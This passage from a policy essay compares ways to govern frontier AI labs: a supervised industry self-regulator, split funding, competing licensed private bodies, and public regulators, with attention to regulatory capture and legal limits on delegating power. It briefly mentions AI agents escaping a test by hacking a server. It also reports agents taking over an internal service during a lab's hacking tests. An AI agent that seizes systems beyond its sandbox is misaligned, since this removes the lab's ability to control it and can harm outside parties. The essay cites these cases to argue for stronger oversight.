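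Thomas's July design is meant to prevent capture. Independent governors would outnumber industry ones by two or three, and each new governor would need majority support from both groups. The money would come from a levy on companies that sell computing power, not from the labs directly. The levy would spread the cost, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft are among the biggest sellers of computing power and also develop AI models, so some dependence on AI developers would remain.

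Nguyen and colleagues doubt that the make-up of a board can solve the problem. They compare the proposals to credit-rating agencies, which took money from the issuers whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 crisis. They would split the work and its funding:

- **Standards:** money from outside the industry would pay for deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean.
- **Tools:** the labs would pay for shared testing software and equipment.
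- **Evaluations:** institutions with a record of public service, such as RAND, would test the models.

They would also tie each lab's multi-year funding commitment to guaranteed access to its models, including unreleased ones, so that a lab could not quietly withdraw either. This is the most convincing answer to capture, because the labs would have no financial hold over the people who write the standards. It depends on finding a neutral funder, but writing standards costs much less than testing models, so a charity or a modest public grant might be enough.

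Graham Steele argues more broadly in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader* (2026), written for the Roosevelt Institute, that self-regulators can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. Thomas's design is partly consistent with this view, since the supervisor could act against a lab directly if the industry body did not.

### A dozen members instead of 3,200

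FINRA can expel a small broker with little effect on the market. A self-regulatory body for AI might have a dozen members, each with great political influence, and suspending one lab's main product could disrupt thousands of businesses. Members could also form blocs, especially since some own shares in others.

Thomas answers that a small membership is easier to watch. A frontier lab could not hide the way Madoff did among thousands of brokers. Labs also have a reason to want their rivals inspected, because a rule that is easy for one company to follow may be burdensome for another. That incentive would be weaker for rules that all the labs found burdensome.

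The number of members also affects the size of the board. In April, Thomas wanted a seat for every lab, which would make a board of 26 with 12 labs and 14 independent governors. By July he preferred that members elect a few industry governors once membership passed a certain size. Five elected governors and seven independent ones would make a board of 12. An elected governor also has less reason to argue for a single company.

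If members could decide who counts as a frontier developer, they could define the term to suit themselves. Thomas would not let members make that decision, and neither would Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy. In the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), Hoefer adds that any compulsory system should expire after five years unless Congress votes to renew it. An expiry date would force a public review, but it would also give the labs a scheduled opportunity to lobby for weaker rules.

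### Small and open-weight developers

Thomas would start with entities that have a model trained with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). Only a handful of models reach that threshold today. He argues that a company that can pay to train such a model can also afford to comply.

This argument is persuasive now but may not remain so. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that today's frontier soon becomes ordinary, so a fixed threshold eventually covers smaller firms. Some thresholds also missed early reasoning models, whose abilities came partly from training after the main run. Ball would regulate the leading companies and everything they develop, rather than particular models. Thomas would let the supervisor update the threshold and eventually replace it with a test of capability.

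Open-weight models fit the system badly because their developers might be abroad and have no reason to join. Thomas would put the duty on American companies that run the models. These companies could use only models on a government registry and would have to declare that they had not weakened a model's safeguards. Officials would test the registry's models at public expense, which answers much of the complaint about cost.

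Thomas's plan would give companies that deploy open-weight models no part in governing the body, while Hassabis would put people from the open-source community on the board. Hassabis's approach is fairer to developers whose products the tests could exclude. Neither plan would stop a criminal from downloading a model and running it privately, so the registry would mainly control business use.

### Limits on delegating power

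Under the US Constitution, Congress generally cannot give a private body power to coerce others unless public officials keep ultimate control. The brokerage Alpine Securities used this principle to challenge FINRA. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the case. FINRA changed its rules, and in April 2026 a lower court rejected Alpine's broader challenge.

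An AI body could therefore probably survive a court challenge if a federal agency approved its rules and reviewed its heaviest penalties before they took effect. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that this oversight would defeat the purpose of such a body. Each approval and appeal takes time, and supporters want self-regulation mainly because it is fast.

The SEC's history supports Cato's view. In the 1930s its chairman, William O. Douglas, expected the government to keep its "shotgun" behind the door, ready but preferably unused. After self-regulation repeatedly fell short, Congress widened the SEC's powers in 1975, and the agency came to control much more of the detail.

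Thomas's own plans moved in the same direction within three months. In April he wanted minor changes, such as updates to a test, to take effect at once, with the supervisor free to suspend them later. In July he wrote that the supervisor must approve all new rules. If the supervisor took two months to approve each one, a rule about hacking tests might be out of date before it took effect. A statute could shorten the delay by setting deadlines for approval and letting technical staff update test questions without changing the rule.

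Cato proposes instead to divide the job among several private bodies, each supervised by an agency that already knows the subject. A body for cyber risks might answer to the cybersecurity agency CISA, and one for biological risks to the health department. The private bodies could test models, write methods and recommend repairs. Only a federal agency could compel disclosure, impose a penalty or block a release, except where it had promptly reviewed a private body's decision to do so. CAISI would define which models count as frontier models and set a minimum standard for all the bodies.

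Keeping coercive powers with public bodies would make the system easier to defend in court. Dividing oversight by subject is less convincing. The same model can help with hacking and biology, so a lab would have to satisfy several bodies before each release. No existing agency is an obvious choice to oversee loss of control, and if an AI agent escaped from a biology test by hacking a server, two bodies might each expect the other to act.

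Secrecy would be a problem under any of these designs. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every frontier model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. They propose three levels of disclosure from the first day: public ratings, confidential findings for the lab, and classified details for the government. They also want seats for allied governments and public interest groups, because other countries may not trust a certificate from a body that American companies fund.

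### Licensed private bodies that compete

Ball would go further than Cato and let private regulators compete for labs' business. The government would license several regulators, each with its own standards and ways of checking that labs meet them. A lab could choose one or stay outside the system. If it joined and met the standards, people harmed by a customer's misuse of its model could no longer sue it for compensation under tort law.

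Labs might choose the most lenient body. In the version Thomas describes, the safeguard against this is collective punishment. If five labs joined the same body and a serious failure at one led the government to withdraw the body's licence, all five would lose their legal protection. Each lab would therefore have a reason to avoid a lax body and to report a careless fellow member.

Thomas objects that the pressure weakens if a body has few members, since a lab might join one with no rivals in it. He suggests a minimum membership. But if all the leading labs joined one body, the government might hesitate to punish them all for one lab's mistake, and the labs would know it. It might be better to penalize the lab at fault first, and the others only if the body had ignored warnings.

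The reward may also be too weak. A lab that expected a catastrophe to bankrupt it anyway would gain little from protection against lawsuits over that catastrophe. Under this protection, a hospital that criminals attacked with a lab's model could also lose the right to claim compensation from the lab. The protection covers only misuse by customers, so a lab would still be liable if its own agents hacked an outsider during a test.

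A related California bill, SB 813, was still pending in April 2026. Under it, a state commission would license independent organisations to verify AI companies, and verified companies would get some protection from liability. Participation would also be voluntary.

### Choosing between them

| | Public regulator, as in the EU | Supervised industry body, as Thomas proposes | Competing licensed bodies, as Ball proposes |
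|---|---|---|---|
| Who must take part | Every provider the law covers | Every lab above the threshold | Nobody |
| Who writes the detailed rules | The regulator, with outside experts | The industry body, with the supervisor's approval | Each private body |
| Strongest penalty | Removal from the market, or a fine of up to 3% of turnover | Suspension of a model, or a ban on the lab | Loss of legal protection |
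| Main weakness | Shortage of specialists, and political pressure | Capture by members | Competition to be lenient |

A self-regulatory organisation makes sense only where there are labs to fund it, lend it staff and follow its rules. That probably means the United States and China. Most other countries have few frontier labs or none, but they can still control what companies sell on their territory. A small public regulator is more realistic for them. It would have the power to demand information and block a model, and a national institute would advise it on tests.

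The choice between a public regulator and a supervised industry body is closer in the United States. A public regulator is easier to hold to account, since Congress can question its head and courts can review its decisions directly. An industry body could hire better engineers and might change its rules faster. The case for the industry body depends on that expertise and speed, so Congress should choose it only if the supervising agency has firm deadlines and can check the body's work. An agency without its own engineers would end up approving whatever the labs' experts wrote.

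Legislators can check any draft law against OpenAI's decision in July 2026 to restart its hacking tests two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service. The draft should name someone outside the company who would have learned of the discovery in time and had the power to stop the restart. Whether the EU's Act does this depends on how officials and courts read its research exemption. Thomas's design comes closer, because examiners would audit a lab's practices during training as well as after release, and safety staff from all the labs would form a committee with direct access to the body's board. It would still need a rule requiring the lab to report such a discovery within hours. Ball's system would help only if OpenAI had opted in and its chosen body had such a rule.
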